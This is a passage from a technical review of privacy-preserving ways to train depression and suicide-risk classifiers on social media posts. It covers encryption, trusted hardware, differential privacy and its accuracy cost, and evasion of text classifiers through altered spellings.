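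The overhead of encryption depends heavily on the size of the update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) encrypted models that predict cardiovascular disease. With logistic regression, the encrypted update was 1.8 KB and took about 5 milliseconds to encrypt. With a neural network, it was 5.4 MB and took 13 milliseconds. Accuracy changed very little. *FedShield-LLM* (2025) encrypted the LoRA updates of a larger language model. Encryption took each client about 15 seconds and decryption took less than a second, which are delays that clinics could accept.

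Phones are less suitable for fully homomorphic encryption. *Understanding the Resource Cost of Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Quantum Federated Learning* (2026) found that encryption typically added 20 to 30 minutes to training and greatly increased memory use, and concluded that it was impractical for large numbers of devices. The models were partly quantum, so the exact figures don't apply to text classifiers.

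Kanpak and colleagues keep the finished model encrypted too. Each client trains an adapter and a final layer on a frozen language model. It keeps the adapter and uploads the encrypted change to the final layer once. The server combines these changes without decrypting them. To classify a text, a client runs the language model locally and sends the encrypted result to the server, which applies the shared final layer. The client gets back only a label, which the other clients help to decrypt.

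This design prevents attacks that need the model's weights or probabilities. It also avoids repeated updates, which can make people easier to identify. Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack that combined a client's updates from many rounds and identified 25.3% of training members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.18% from a single snapshot.

On four text tasks and one image task, the encrypted system reached 61–79% accuracy, while clients training alone reached 20–48%. It kept 85–96% of the accuracy of a model that all the clients could see. But classifying one text took 7 to 29 minutes on a single processor core, or about 1 to 4 minutes with a graphics processor. Even with the graphics processor, classifying two hundred flagged posts would take at least three hours. Clients also have to trust the server to follow the protocol, because they can't tell whether an encrypted number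 it sends them to decrypt is a label or part of the model.

Among studies of health-related posts, only the one by Vasconcelos and colleagues may have encrypted its gradients.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its memory hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so clients can check the program before they send anything. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), clients do less work when a TEE adds up their updates than they do in protocols like the one with masks.

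TEEs slow training only slightly. In *Private Computation Space* (2026), an agricultural project with small Raspberry Pi computers as clients, moving the server into a TEE lengthened each round by less than 2%, because training at the clients took up most of the round. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) tested Intel's version with one server and three clients. The full encrypted system doubled the running time, but the TEE accounted for only a little of the increase.

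Google now uses TEEs to train models for its Gboard keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates and all training takes place in TEEs on Google's servers. Each upload comes with a list of the programs that may process it. Google publishes the code of those programs in a public log, and phones check the log before uploading. The decryption keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days.

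This change brought in many more phones. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days, because many phones never got a task or couldn't finish it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. For English, training took three weeks instead of two months. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result, and the best new model needed only a third of the privacy budget, the number that sets this limit. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

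Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it proposed in 2024, but people's data leave their phones. An app that used this system for a depression classifier could not truthfully promise users that their posts stay on the device. Users would have to trust the chip makers and rely on outsiders to read the published code. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. The largest models they have trained this way have 10 million weights, compared with BERT's 110 million, and they have tested the system on keyboards rather than health posts.

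### Sending something other than updates

Some designs avoid exchanging model updates altogether:

| Design | Who holds what | What they send | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split learning | A client has posts and the model's first layers; the server has the later layers | The first layers' output for each post, and gradients in return | The words of the posts; the labels |
| Vertical federated learning | A platform has posts; a hospital has diagnoses of the same people | Numbers that summarise each person's posts, and gradients in return | Who is a patient; their diagnosis |
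| Distillation | Each client has labelled posts and its own model; all have the same unlabelled texts | Each model's probabilities for the shared texts | Whether a certain text was in the training data; the client's mix of labels |
| Synthetic posts | A data holder has real posts | Invented posts that resemble them | Details of real posts, within the limit set by differential privacy |

Researchers seem to have rarely tried these designs on health-related posts. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite four earlier federated studies of mental health posts but describe none of them as using these designs.

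**Split learning** helps phones that can't hold a whole model, such as the two in FedTherapist that could not load LLaMA-7B. The phone runs only the first few layers and sends the result to the server. But BERT produces 768 numbers per token at each layer, so 3,000 posts of 30 tokens would come to

3,000 × 30 × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 276 MB

in each direction for every pass over the posts, compared with about 1.2 MB for a LoRA update. If the phone runs only the embedding table, the server can look up each row of numbers and read the post. Running more layers on the phone makes this harder but defeats some of the purpose.

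The label also leaks if the phone keeps the final layer and sends gradients back to the server. In a two-class classifier, these gradients are the final-layer weights multiplied by the prediction error (the predicted probability minus the true label), so they point in opposite directions for depressed users and controls, as the bias gradients in an update do.

**Vertical federated learning** applies the same idea to organisations that hold different information about the same people. It suits health research because a hospital can supply clinicians' diagnoses as labels. The social media platform turns a person's posts into a list of numbers. The hospital uses these numbers to predict the diagnosis and sends a gradient back to the platform.

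*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) linked the two kinds of data centrally, by asking patients at an emergency department to share both their Facebook posts and their medical records. The study compared 114 patients who had a recorded diagnosis of depression with 569 who did not, using more than 500,000 posts. Using only posts from before the diagnosis, a model ranked a random depressed patient above a random control 69% of the time. This rose to 72% when it used posts from just the six months before the diagnosis.

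A vertical version would first have to match patients with accounts. Cryptographic matching can hide the people who appear on only one list, but at least one side normally learns who appears on both, so the platform might find out who had been to the hospital. The platform would also need a cut-off date for each person, to leave out posts written after the diagnosis. A real diagnosis date is health data, so the hospital would have to send similar dates for the controls. During training, the platform could use the gradients to sort the patients into two groups by diagnosis, as in split learning, unless the hospital encrypted the gradients or added noise to them. Both organisations would also have to take part whenever anyone used the finished model.

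**Distillation** lets clients use different models. Each client trains a model on its own posts, then uses it to estimate the probability of depression for every text in a shared unlabelled collection. The server averages these probabilities, and the clients train their models to reproduce the averages. For 10,000 texts, a client sends about 40 KB. The shared texts need to resemble health posts, which raises the question of whose posts to use.

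Whoever chooses the shared texts can include a post by someone they suspect is in a clinic's data. The clinic's model then returns a probability for that post, which they can use in a membership inference attack. The design also makes little sense when each client holds only one user's data, because a model trained only on posts labelled "depressed" would give nearly every shared text a high probability of depression and so reveal the user's label.

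**Synthetic posts** come from a language model trained on real ones. Without protection, the model may repeat sentences from its training data. If it is trained under differential privacy, researchers can share the synthetic posts and train any number of classifiers on them without using up more of the privacy budget. But limiting each person's influence on the model tends to remove whatever only a few people write about. The suicide-risk data that Shelat and colleagues used include a clinical factor that appears in only 8 posts, and a generator trained this way would probably fail to reproduce it. Training the generator also requires either collecting the real posts in one place or using federated learning. Daly and colleagues mention synthetic data as another possible use of their TEE system.

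### Consent and donated data

Researchers still need consent with any of these designs. In data donation, people download a copy of their account data and give it to researchers, as the young people in *Seeing Is Not Knowing* did with their private messages. European users have a legal right to such a copy. The researchers know that each donor agreed, but they still hold a collection of sensitive posts. Private messages also include text from people who didn't agree to the donation, so a donation tool should ideally remove that text before the upload.

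People can also agree to let their phones take part in training. Abdelkadir and colleagues imagine a patient or social media user who enrols in a monitoring system or agrees to share data with a research team. Phone owners can opt out of Google's keyboard training, but an opt-out setting is not the explicit consent that the GDPR mentions for health data. A health project that relied on consent would have to ask people to opt in. It should also tell them if the server can read their label from an update.

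Consent is hard to withdraw completely. Researchers can delete a donated file, and a phone can stop taking part, but the trained model still reflects the person's posts. Under secure aggregation, the server can't subtract the person's past updates because it never had access to them individually. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data, which takes a lot of computation if many people leave at different times.

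People who agree to donate their data may also differ from those who refuse. Sadilek and colleagues suggest that many people would contribute to health research but hesitate to share raw data, so federated training might attract a broader group than donation. This is plausible, but their study reused existing datasets and did not test it.

### Classifying posts without training on them

A phone can also classify its owner's posts using a ready-made language model with no further training, so no posts or model updates have to leave the device. Abdelkadir and colleagues decided against testing classification without further training, partly because it would mean sending posts to a central server, which is no longer necessary with small models.

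So far, untuned small models have had poor accuracy. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested nine small models on six classification tasks with Reddit posts. The two best, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 Mini (about 4 billion weights each), averaged 45.5% and 47.0% accuracy. Always giving the most common label in each task would average about 60%. The prompts did not list the possible labels, which may have lowered the scores. Adding a few labelled examples helped, but Zhang and colleagues still considered the accuracy too low for practical use.

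They then trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen-3 on the posts from all six tasks and called the result Menta. Unlike the previous approach, this one involves training on people's posts, but it needs none from the phone's owner. The table compares Menta's accuracy with that of Mental-FLAN-T5, an earlier model about three times as large.

| Task | Always the most common label | Menta | Mental-FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
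| Stress | 52% | 82% | 80% |
| Depression | 73% | 80% | 76% |
| Depression severity, four levels | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 51% | 60% | 68% |
| Any sign of suicide risk | 78% | 51% | 87% |
| Suicide risk, five levels | 34% | 35% | 48% |

Menta is clearly useful for stress, somewhat useful for depression and close to useless for suicide risk. When judging whether a user shows any sign of suicide risk, it was right 51% of the time, which is about what a coin toss would give and much worse than a program that always answers yes. Accuracy is a crude measure here, since such a program would never identify the users who show no sign of risk. These models date from 2025, and newer small models may do better.

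Menta is practical to run on a good phone. It used about 3 GB of memory on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, but the app cuts off texts after 6,000 characters, or around 1,000 words. The average depressed user in Abdelkadir and colleagues' data wrote more than 6,000 words. An app could classify posts one at a time and combine the results, but the scores in the table don't show how well that would work. The privacy benefit also depends on what the app does with the result. If it alerts a clinic or a relative whenever it detects a risk, the label leaves the phone even though the posts do not.

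## Differential privacy and its cost in accuracy

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but their sum and the finished model can still reveal information about individuals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise during training, so that the same model is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. The noise also makes the model less accurate. In tests on health posts, the loss ranged from almost nothing to everything the model had learned, partly because researchers protected different things and added the noise in different places.

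### What ε and δ mean

The basic idea is older than machine learning. In a survey about suicidal thoughts, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People who have had such thoughts say "yes" 75% of the time and everyone else says it 25% of the time, so a "yes" proves little about anyone. Researchers can still estimate the total. If 30% of a large group say "yes", about 10% have had suicidal thoughts, because 10% × 0.75 + 90% × 0.25 = 30%. Social scientists have used this method for decades, according to Sawhney, Neerkaje and colleagues (2022), in *How Much User Context Do We Need?*

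Differential privacy makes this a general rule. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results. Here, A is the whole training procedure, including its random noise. In the survey, any answer is at most three times as likely from one person as from another, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is 0.

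δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails. A procedure that published each person's posts with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be well below 1 divided by the number of people. Abdelkadir and colleagues used 0.00001 with 3,967 training users.

Leaving δ aside, ε limits how much an attacker can learn about whether someone took part:

new odds ≤ e^ε × old odds

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an applicant was in a depression study. The table shows the highest probability the employer could reach by examining the model, and the highest for someone who starts at 50%.

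| ε | Odds grow at most | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% | 73% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.6% | 99.995% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | practically 100% | practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But at ε = 10 the guarantee allows near-certainty, so any real protection depends on attacks being weaker than the theory permits. The same rule limits membership inference. An attack with a 5% false-positive rate can find at most 13.6% of the training texts when each text has a budget of ε = 1. The attack by Hughes and colleagues found 19%, which a budget of ε = 1 would have ruled out. At ε = 10, the rule would allow an attack to find all the training texts.

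Researchers have not agreed on a safe privacy budget. Sawhney and colleagues found budgets from 0.01 to 7 in the literature, often chosen with little justification, and consider values below 1 strongly private.

Differential privacy limits only how much a person's own participation adds to what a model can reveal about them. Even with a very small ε, a model that learns that people who post at 4 a.m. are often depressed will apply this to users who never took part in the training.

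### A post, a user or a whole dataset

The same ε can mean very different protection, depending on what counts as one person's data.

Many studies of language models apply differential privacy to each text separately. Chua and colleagues point out that people who contribute more texts then get weaker protection. In the simplest bound, a user with k posts has a total privacy budget of k × ε, so a user with 3,000 posts at ε = 1 each has a total of 3,000. Tighter bounds exist for some training methods, but the imbalance remains. In the company emails that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had 2 messages and one sender had 5,049.

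Differential privacy that protects only single posts is a poor fit for depression detection, which often relies on a user's whole history. It can hide whether the data include one particular post, but the user's thousands of other posts still reveal that they took part. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2025) warns of the same problem in private chats.

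User-level protection covers all of a person's posts together. It suits training on phones, because one phone's update normally covers one person's posts. With centrally stored data, researchers can average the gradients from a user's posts and then limit the size of that average. They can also cap the number of posts per user and protect each post more strongly. A higher cap leaves more training data but requires more noise. When Chua and colleagues tried caps of 2, 5 and 10 emails per sender, 5 worked best at ε = 1 and 10 worked best at ε = 8.

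If the clients are clinics, the protected unit could be a clinic's whole dataset, which also protects every patient in it. But hiding one clinic's contribution to an average over only three takes a lot of noise. A clinic can instead add noise during its own training to protect each patient separately. This is much easier if the clinic is large, because each patient is hidden among more people.

### Clipping, noise and adding up the loss

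Noise can only hide a contribution of limited size, so private training clips every update first:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of the update)

An update's length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and C is the clipping bound. With C = 1, an update of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update shorter than 1 stays as it is. Clipping preserves an update's direction and prevents a very unusual user from having more influence than anyone else. Weighting the updates by number of posts, as federated averaging does, would again give some users more influence, so private training needs equal or capped weights.

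The next step adds Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers from a bell curve, one for each trained weight:

noisy average = (sum of clipped updates + noise) / number of users

The standard deviation of the noise is C times a number called the noise multiplier. A higher multiplier gives a lower ε.

Each round reveals a little more, so the privacy loss adds up. With a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 0.00001, one round has an ε of about 4.4. If every user takes part in all 100 rounds, simple addition gives a total of about 440. A more careful calculation gives about 92, because the worst case is very unlikely to occur in every round. Picking users at random for each round lowers the total further, since an attacker can't tell which rounds included a given person.

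Reported privacy budgets often leave out tuning, although every trial run on the same data reveals some information about that data. Abdelkadir and colleagues tried several step sizes and numbers of rounds, but their ε values appear to cover only a single run.

### Who adds the noise

In the formula above, the server adds noise once, after summing the updates. This protects people from anyone who sees the finished model, but the server sees every update before that, so it could still read a user's label from the signs of that user's update.

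If users don't trust the server, each phone can add noise before it sends anything. Without any other protection, each phone has to add as much noise as a trusted server would add once to the total. The noise from different phones partly cancels in the sum, but with n users it is still √n times as large as the server's noise would be.

Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise. With n phones, each adds only a small share of the noise, with a standard deviation 1/√n times that of the full amount. One share alone would give little protection, but the server receives only the sum of the updates, which contains the full amount of noise. If some phones drop out, or dishonest ones leave out their noise, the total is too small, so each phone should add slightly more than its share. Trusted hardware can also add the noise once, without letting the server operator see the updates.

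The difference is large. In Abdelkadir and colleagues' simulation, a client fraction of 70% means 2,777 users per round. With a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the average has a typical length of

√(number of weights) / 2,777 if added once to the sum

√(number of weights) / √2,777 if added in full by each client

| What the clients train | Trained weights | Noise added once | Noise added by each client |
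|---|---|---|---|
| All of BERT | 110,000,000 | 3.8 | 199 |
| LoRA adapter | 295,000 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Small classifier on a frozen BERT | 769 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

After clipping, the average of the real updates has a length of at most 1. It is usually much shorter, because updates from depressed users and controls partly cancel each other out.

Comparing lengths in a single round overstates the effect of the noise, because noise points in a new random direction every round, while useful changes tend to point in similar directions. Over 100 rounds, the useful part can grow 100-fold but the noise only about 10-fold. If the average update had a length of 0.3 and always pointed the same way, it would add up to 30. If the server added the noise once per round, the noise would add up to 38 for all of BERT or 2 for the adapter. If each client added it in full, the totals would be 1,990 and 103.

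Most of the noise also goes in directions that barely affect the model's answers. Noise of length 3.8 spread over 110 million weights comes to only 0.00036 per weight, but noise of length 199 comes to 0.019, and BERT's weights are typically only a few hundredths in size. Within a few rounds, that much noise could destroy much of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Results for depression and suicide risk

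Abdelkadir and colleagues added differential privacy to their simulation with one user per client. For depression, they used BERT with FedProx and a clipping bound of 1. The table shows macro F1 for two client fractions, and its last row gives the results for BERT with FedProx and no noise.

| ε | Depression, 10% | Depression, 70% | Suicide risk, 10% | Suicide risk, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.86 | 34.86 | 34.55 | 32.07 |
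| 5 | 31.73 | 34.86 | 34.55 | 32.07 |
| 10 | 34.86 | 38.57 | 32.08 | 30.91 |
| 50 | 39.67 | 50.56 | 46.28 | 65.58 |
| 100 | 49.03 | 67.97 | 34.35 | 69.07 |
| No noise | 77.57 | 76.13 | 78.48 | 79.93 |

The number 34.86 appears four times for a simple reason. The depression test set has 1,136 users, 528 depressed and 608 controls. If a model calls all of them healthy, its F1 score for controls is

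2 × 608 / (1,136 + 608) = 0.6972

and its F1 score for depressed users is 0. The average is 34.86%, exactly the score in the table, so those models learned nothing useful. A model that calls everyone depressed scores 31.73. The scores of 34.55 and 32.07 for suicide risk also come from giving every test user the same label. In total, nine of the 20 private results are scores of this kind.

The depression model's macro F1 of 50.56 at ε = 50 was close to the score of about 50 expected from tossing a coin for each user. Its average recall was 54.34%, compared with 50% for a coin. Abdelkadir and colleagues report a drop of 27.01 points at this privacy budget, but they compare a private model trained with 70% of clients to a non-private one trained with 10%. With 70% in both cases, the drop is 25.57 points.

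With 70% of clients, the models clearly learned something about suicide risk at ε = 50, and about both conditions at ε = 100. But at ε = 100, the guarantee lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 10⁴³, which is no limit in practice. The noise may still stop some attacks, such as the one by Shrikanth and colleagues, but a developer would have to test it against each one.

The size of the loss at ε = 100 is also uncertain. Over five runs with 70% of clients, BERT averaged 68.5 for suicide risk with noise and 67.0 without it. The noise is unlikely to have helped. The private runs used FedOpt while the others used federated averaging, and scores in both groups varied by about four points from run to run.

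Sampling a smaller fraction of clients gave worse results at the higher privacy budgets. With 397 users per round instead of 2,777, the same noise has a length of 26 instead of 3.8 in one case, and 526 instead of 199 in another. Sampling fewer users also lowers the privacy loss per round, which allows less noise, but apparently not enough to compensate.

To find out why accuracy fell, Abdelkadir and colleagues looked at the 50 words that most affected each depression model's predictions. At ε = 100 with 70% of clients, 16% of these words seemed relevant to depression, such as "prescribed", "aching" and "vanish". At ε = 50, the words included "premise" and "Eurovision", and at ε = 10 they included "Egypt", "penguins" and "witchcraft". The researchers conclude that noise distorts rare but informative words. (Their text lists F1 scores of 49.12 and 54.34 for the two stricter budgets, but these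 are the recall figures. The F1 scores are 38.57 and 50.56.)

The explanation is plausible, since differential privacy is meant to hide whatever depends on only a few people. If five of 2,777 users mention lithium, their clipped updates can shift that word's 768-number vector by at most 5/2,777. Adding noise just once shifts it by about 28/2,777. The updates for a word that 1,000 users write are much more likely to stand out from the noise.

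The word lists are weak evidence that the model lost rare words first, though, because a model that does no better than guessing will have arbitrary top words even if it lost everything at once. The analysis also didn't include a model without noise, so it is unclear whether 16% is low.

The loss in accuracy also depends on where the noise is added. The paper says each client clips its update and adds noise before sending it, but doesn't specify whether each client adds the full amount or only a share, and doesn't list the noise multipliers. If each client added the full amount, the results show how much accuracy is lost by protecting users from the server without secure aggregation. Adding the noise once could then reduce accuracy much less at the same ε. Abdelkadir and colleagues repeated some runs with MentalBERT and with other aggregation rules, and conclude that the loss doesn't depend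 on these choices. Those runs don't resolve the question about the noise, and several of them again scored close to what a model gets by giving everyone the same label.

### Earlier attempts

Ji, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Suicidal Ideation with Data Protection in Online Communities*, made one of the first attempts at federated training on posts about suicide. Each user trains a model and sends the server its parameters instead of personal data. In a companion paper, *Knowledge Transferring via Model Aggregation for Online Social Care* (2019), the same researchers tested a similar method on three sets of posts from 99 to 260 users each. The server moves the shared model towards the plain average of the users' models, and the algorithm adds no noise. Both studies relied only on keeping posts on the device to protect privacy. The symbol ε in the companion paper is the server's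 step size, not a privacy budget. The name of the earlier paper's method, AvgDiffLDP, is easy to misread because LDP usually stands for local differential privacy.

Basu, Singha Roy and colleagues (2021) added noise to their models in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy and Federated Learning for BERT Models*. They trained four language models on 2,477 tweets to detect signs of depression and tested them on another 619. In the federated version, ten clients had about 240 tweets each. Five clients took part in each round, and each added noise to its own model. They ran every setting three times. The table shows accuracy, averaged here over the four models.

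| Training | No noise | ε = 15 | ε = 5 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 74.7% | 55.7% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Federated, similar clients | 76.9% | 54.6% | 52.5% | 43.6% |
| Federated, different clients | 73.0% | 49.7% | 57.6% | 46.2% |

Adding noise clearly lowered accuracy, by about 20 points even at ε = 15. Finer comparisons are unreliable because results varied so much between runs. In 14 of the 36 private settings, the standard deviation over the three runs was more than 20 points. RoBERTa's accuracy in one setting was 39.02 ± 35.95. With different clients, BERT had an accuracy of 65% at ε = 5 but only 43% at ε = 15, even though ε = 15 means less noise. The spread would make sense if some runs labelled almost every tweet as depressed and others almost none.

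Basu and colleagues conclude that smaller models such as DistilBERT and ALBERT tolerate noise better than BERT and RoBERTa, but the results vary too much across the three runs to support a ranking. DistilBERT also had the lowest accuracy, about 20%, in federated training at ε = 0.5.

### FedMentor

Sarwar and Roy Dipta's system, FedMentor, seems to avoid the problem. They tested it on three mental health datasets, each with its own privacy budget (0.5, 1.5 or 2.0), and report that the quality of the model's written answers stayed within 0.5% of that of a model trained federatedly without noise. This would be remarkable, because these budgets are far stricter than those at which Abdelkadir and colleagues' models failed.

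However, the method doesn't provide the privacy guarantee. Each client trains its LoRA adapter, adds noise and sends the result, but neither the printed algorithm nor the appendix includes a clipping step. Clipping would limit how far one client's data can move the adapter, and without such a limit, no fixed amount of noise gives a finite ε. The budgets of 0.5 to 2.0 only set the relative amounts of noise for the three datasets.

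The noise is also small. At the start of training, its standard deviation is between 0.002 and 0.024 per weight. The dataset with the most noise has a stated budget of 0.5, but a standard deviation of 0.024 would give an ε of more than 1,000 for a single round (with δ = 0.00001), even if no update were longer than 1.

The algorithm also cuts the noise by a fifth whenever a quality measure falls below a threshold, so the protection depends on how well the model performs. The clients send these quality measures to the server without noise, which could also leak information. The algorithm lowers each budget by a tenth after every round, which changes the amount of noise but doesn't measure the accumulated privacy loss. Sarwar and Roy Dipta acknowledge that they neither added up this loss over rounds nor tested the system with attacks. They describe the protection as user-level, but each client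 is a dataset of more than 3,000 posts.

The quality scores can't show much about the cost of noise either. BERTScore, the measure of meaning, barely moves even when answers become useless. After private training, one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had relevance scores of 0.5, 0.0 and 0.1 out of 100 on the three datasets, down from about 27 or 28 with central training. Its BERTScores were still 82.0, 81.3 and 78.9. (The paper has no federated results without noise for this model, so the noise may not be the cause.)

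Changing the noise also had suspiciously little effect. Sarwar and Roy Dipta varied the strictest budget from 0.1 to 1.0, which changed the noise tenfold for that dataset, but none of the three reported scores for Qwen3-0.6B changed in any digit. Separate training runs would normally differ by at least a few tenths, even with identical settings.

### What lowers the cost

The best evidence that private models can work on health posts comes from Sawhney and colleagues, who trained centrally. They used BERT only to turn each post into 768 numbers, then trained a much smaller network, an LSTM, on the sequence of a user's posts. Their Twitter data had 34,306 labelled tweets from 32,558 users, and each example included the user's earlier posts, so protecting one example nearly protected one user. In their Reddit data, each of the 500 users was one example.

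At a privacy budget of ε = 0.74, macro F1 on the Twitter data fell from 0.75 to 0.68, averaged over 15 runs. On the Reddit data, a graded F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.56. These losses are much smaller than those in the federated studies. The budget limits an attacker's odds to about twice what they were.

Longer histories made up for part of the loss. In a separate test, a private model that included users' earlier tweets scored 0.62 at ε of about 0.6, while a model without noise that used only the latest tweet scored 0.54. In a membership inference attack, the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by 0.02 for the private model with histories and by 0.19 for the single-tweet model without noise. Sawhney and colleagues therefore argue that collecting less data, as the GDPR encourages, may protect people less than using more data under differential privacy.

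The loss in accuracy was greatest for tweets expressing suicidal intent, the ones most important to detect. They made up only about 12% of the labelled tweets, and the model's recall on them dropped from 0.71 to 0.61 at ε = 0.74, meaning it missed 39 in 100 instead of 29. When the researchers made suicidal tweets rarer, recall fell faster with strict privacy budgets than with loose ones, and such tweets would be even rarer in a real population.

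**More users** help because noise added once has to hide only one person, however many there are. With ten times as many users in a round, the noise in the average is a tenth as large. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that a team at Google trained privately from scratch, using a much larger batch of about 518,000 text sequences per step. The length of the noise in the average was only about 0.04 times the clipping bound, compared with 3.8 times in the BERT example, although the model is nine times as large. The team chose the settings using formulas that predict the quality of private models and build on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

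The resulting model has an ε of at most 2, and the team found no memorised text when it tested about a million training samples. The model performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. It answered 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for a non-private model of similar size, the largest gap of any test in the comparison. This fits the pattern with rare words, since a trivia fact may appear in only a few documents. The privacy guarantee also covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, while the average depressed user in Abdelkadir and colleagues' data wrote enough to fill at least six.

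Health projects can't easily get half a million participants per round, so **training fewer weights** is more practical. An adapter with 295,000 weights reduces the length of the noise by a factor of 19 compared with all of BERT. Adapters have a difficulty of their own, because the model multiplies the two matrices:

(B + noise) × (A + noise)

This multiplies the noise in A by the noise in B. The FFA-LoRA method removes that term by freezing A and training only B. All clients then have the same A, so averaging A and B separately no longer introduces an error.

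Recent papers on private adapters report good accuracy:

- *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) tested RoBERTa at ε = 1, 2 and 3. The researchers froze the final classification layer, partly because its few weights are easily harmed by noise. The choice of method mattered less as the budget got looser.
- *FedLoVA* (2026) reports 92.83% accuracy on a film-review benchmark with noise on the updates, and 92.21% for a competing method.
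- *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) found that scores on two general benchmarks fell by about 4–5% on average. The loss was larger on a test of commonsense reasoning. The budget was ε = 25, which is too loose to mean much.

These results may not carry over to health posts. The standard text benchmarks in this work have about 67,000 to 390,000 training examples, while Abdelkadir and colleagues had 3,967 training users. The benchmark studies also tend to protect a smaller unit than a user's whole history. *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026) protects single examples held by six clients. Hiding one sentence among 100,000 takes far less noise than hiding one user's whole history among 4,000. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) also has six clients in its language tests, all of which take part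 in every round. This setup resembles a group of clinics more than thousands of phones.

Noise should reduce accuracy least when a small classifier is trained on top of a frozen language model. In the example with 2,777 users, the length of the noise vector stays below 1 even if every client adds the full amount. Sawhney and colleagues' model has a similar design but a larger trained part. None of the federated health studies described here combined this approach with proper user-level protection, and Abdelkadir and colleagues list adapters as future work. A sensible next test would use their data with a small trained part, noise added once to the sum, and a published noise multiplier.

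**Better pretraining** makes it more useful to train only a small part of the model, because the model has less to learn from the private posts. MentalBERT, for instance, has already learned a good deal about how people write about depression. But *VaultGemma* warns that adding noise only during later training can create a false sense of security, since it doesn't remove anything the model memorised in pretraining. A private depression classifier built on MentalBERT would protect the people whose phones took part in training, but not those who wrote the Reddit posts MentalBERT was pretrained on, and some people could be in both groups.

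## Altered posts that mislead a trained model

In an evasion attack, someone changes a post so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker needs no access to the training data. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals about the people in that data, but it does not prevent evasion.

An adversarial example for text is a post with a small change that leaves the meaning the same for a reader but changes the classifier's answer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, write this as two conditions:

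F(altered post) ≠ F(post)

Sim(altered post, post) ≥ a chosen minimum

F is the classifier's answer, and Sim scores how similar two texts are. The first condition is easy to check, but the second is much harder because no formula reliably measures whether two texts mean the same thing to a reader.

Take a simple detector of drug side effects, which adds up one weight for each word it recognises. Its bias is −1.5, and its weights are 0.4 for "med", 0.6 for "awful" and 2.0 for "insomnia". For the post "med is awful, insomnia", the score is

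−1.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 1.5

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns this score into a probability of 0.82. If the writer types "insomina", the detector doesn't recognise the word, so the score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 then misses the report, although any reader would still understand it. An accidental typo has the same effect as a deliberate one. BERT wouldn't skip the word, because it splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces from its vocabulary, but those pieces may rarely have occurred together in its training data.

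### Who alters posts

Researchers usually call the person who alters a post an attacker, which is often a poor description in health. Someone who hides distress from a detector may be protecting their own privacy, especially if they never agreed to a platform screening them for depression. A defence against evasion would take that protection away, but it might also get help to someone who needs it, and nobody can tell from the detector's output which is happening.

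The best-documented case is in eating disorder communities on Instagram. After Instagram blocked some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users changed the spelling, a response that Chancellor and colleagues studied in *Thyghgapp* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), posts under the respelt tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community. That comparison alone can't establish the university's headline claim that bans make things worse, because the most seriously ill users may also have been the most determined to keep posting. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box.

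People also use unusual spellings for reasons other than avoiding moderation. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, examined more than two million Instagram posts from the same kind of community and found that spelling variation became more common over time. They describe this variation as a way for groups to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. The review *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications* also links the respelt tags to a sense of community, and to young users' feeling that platforms were targeting their self-expression.

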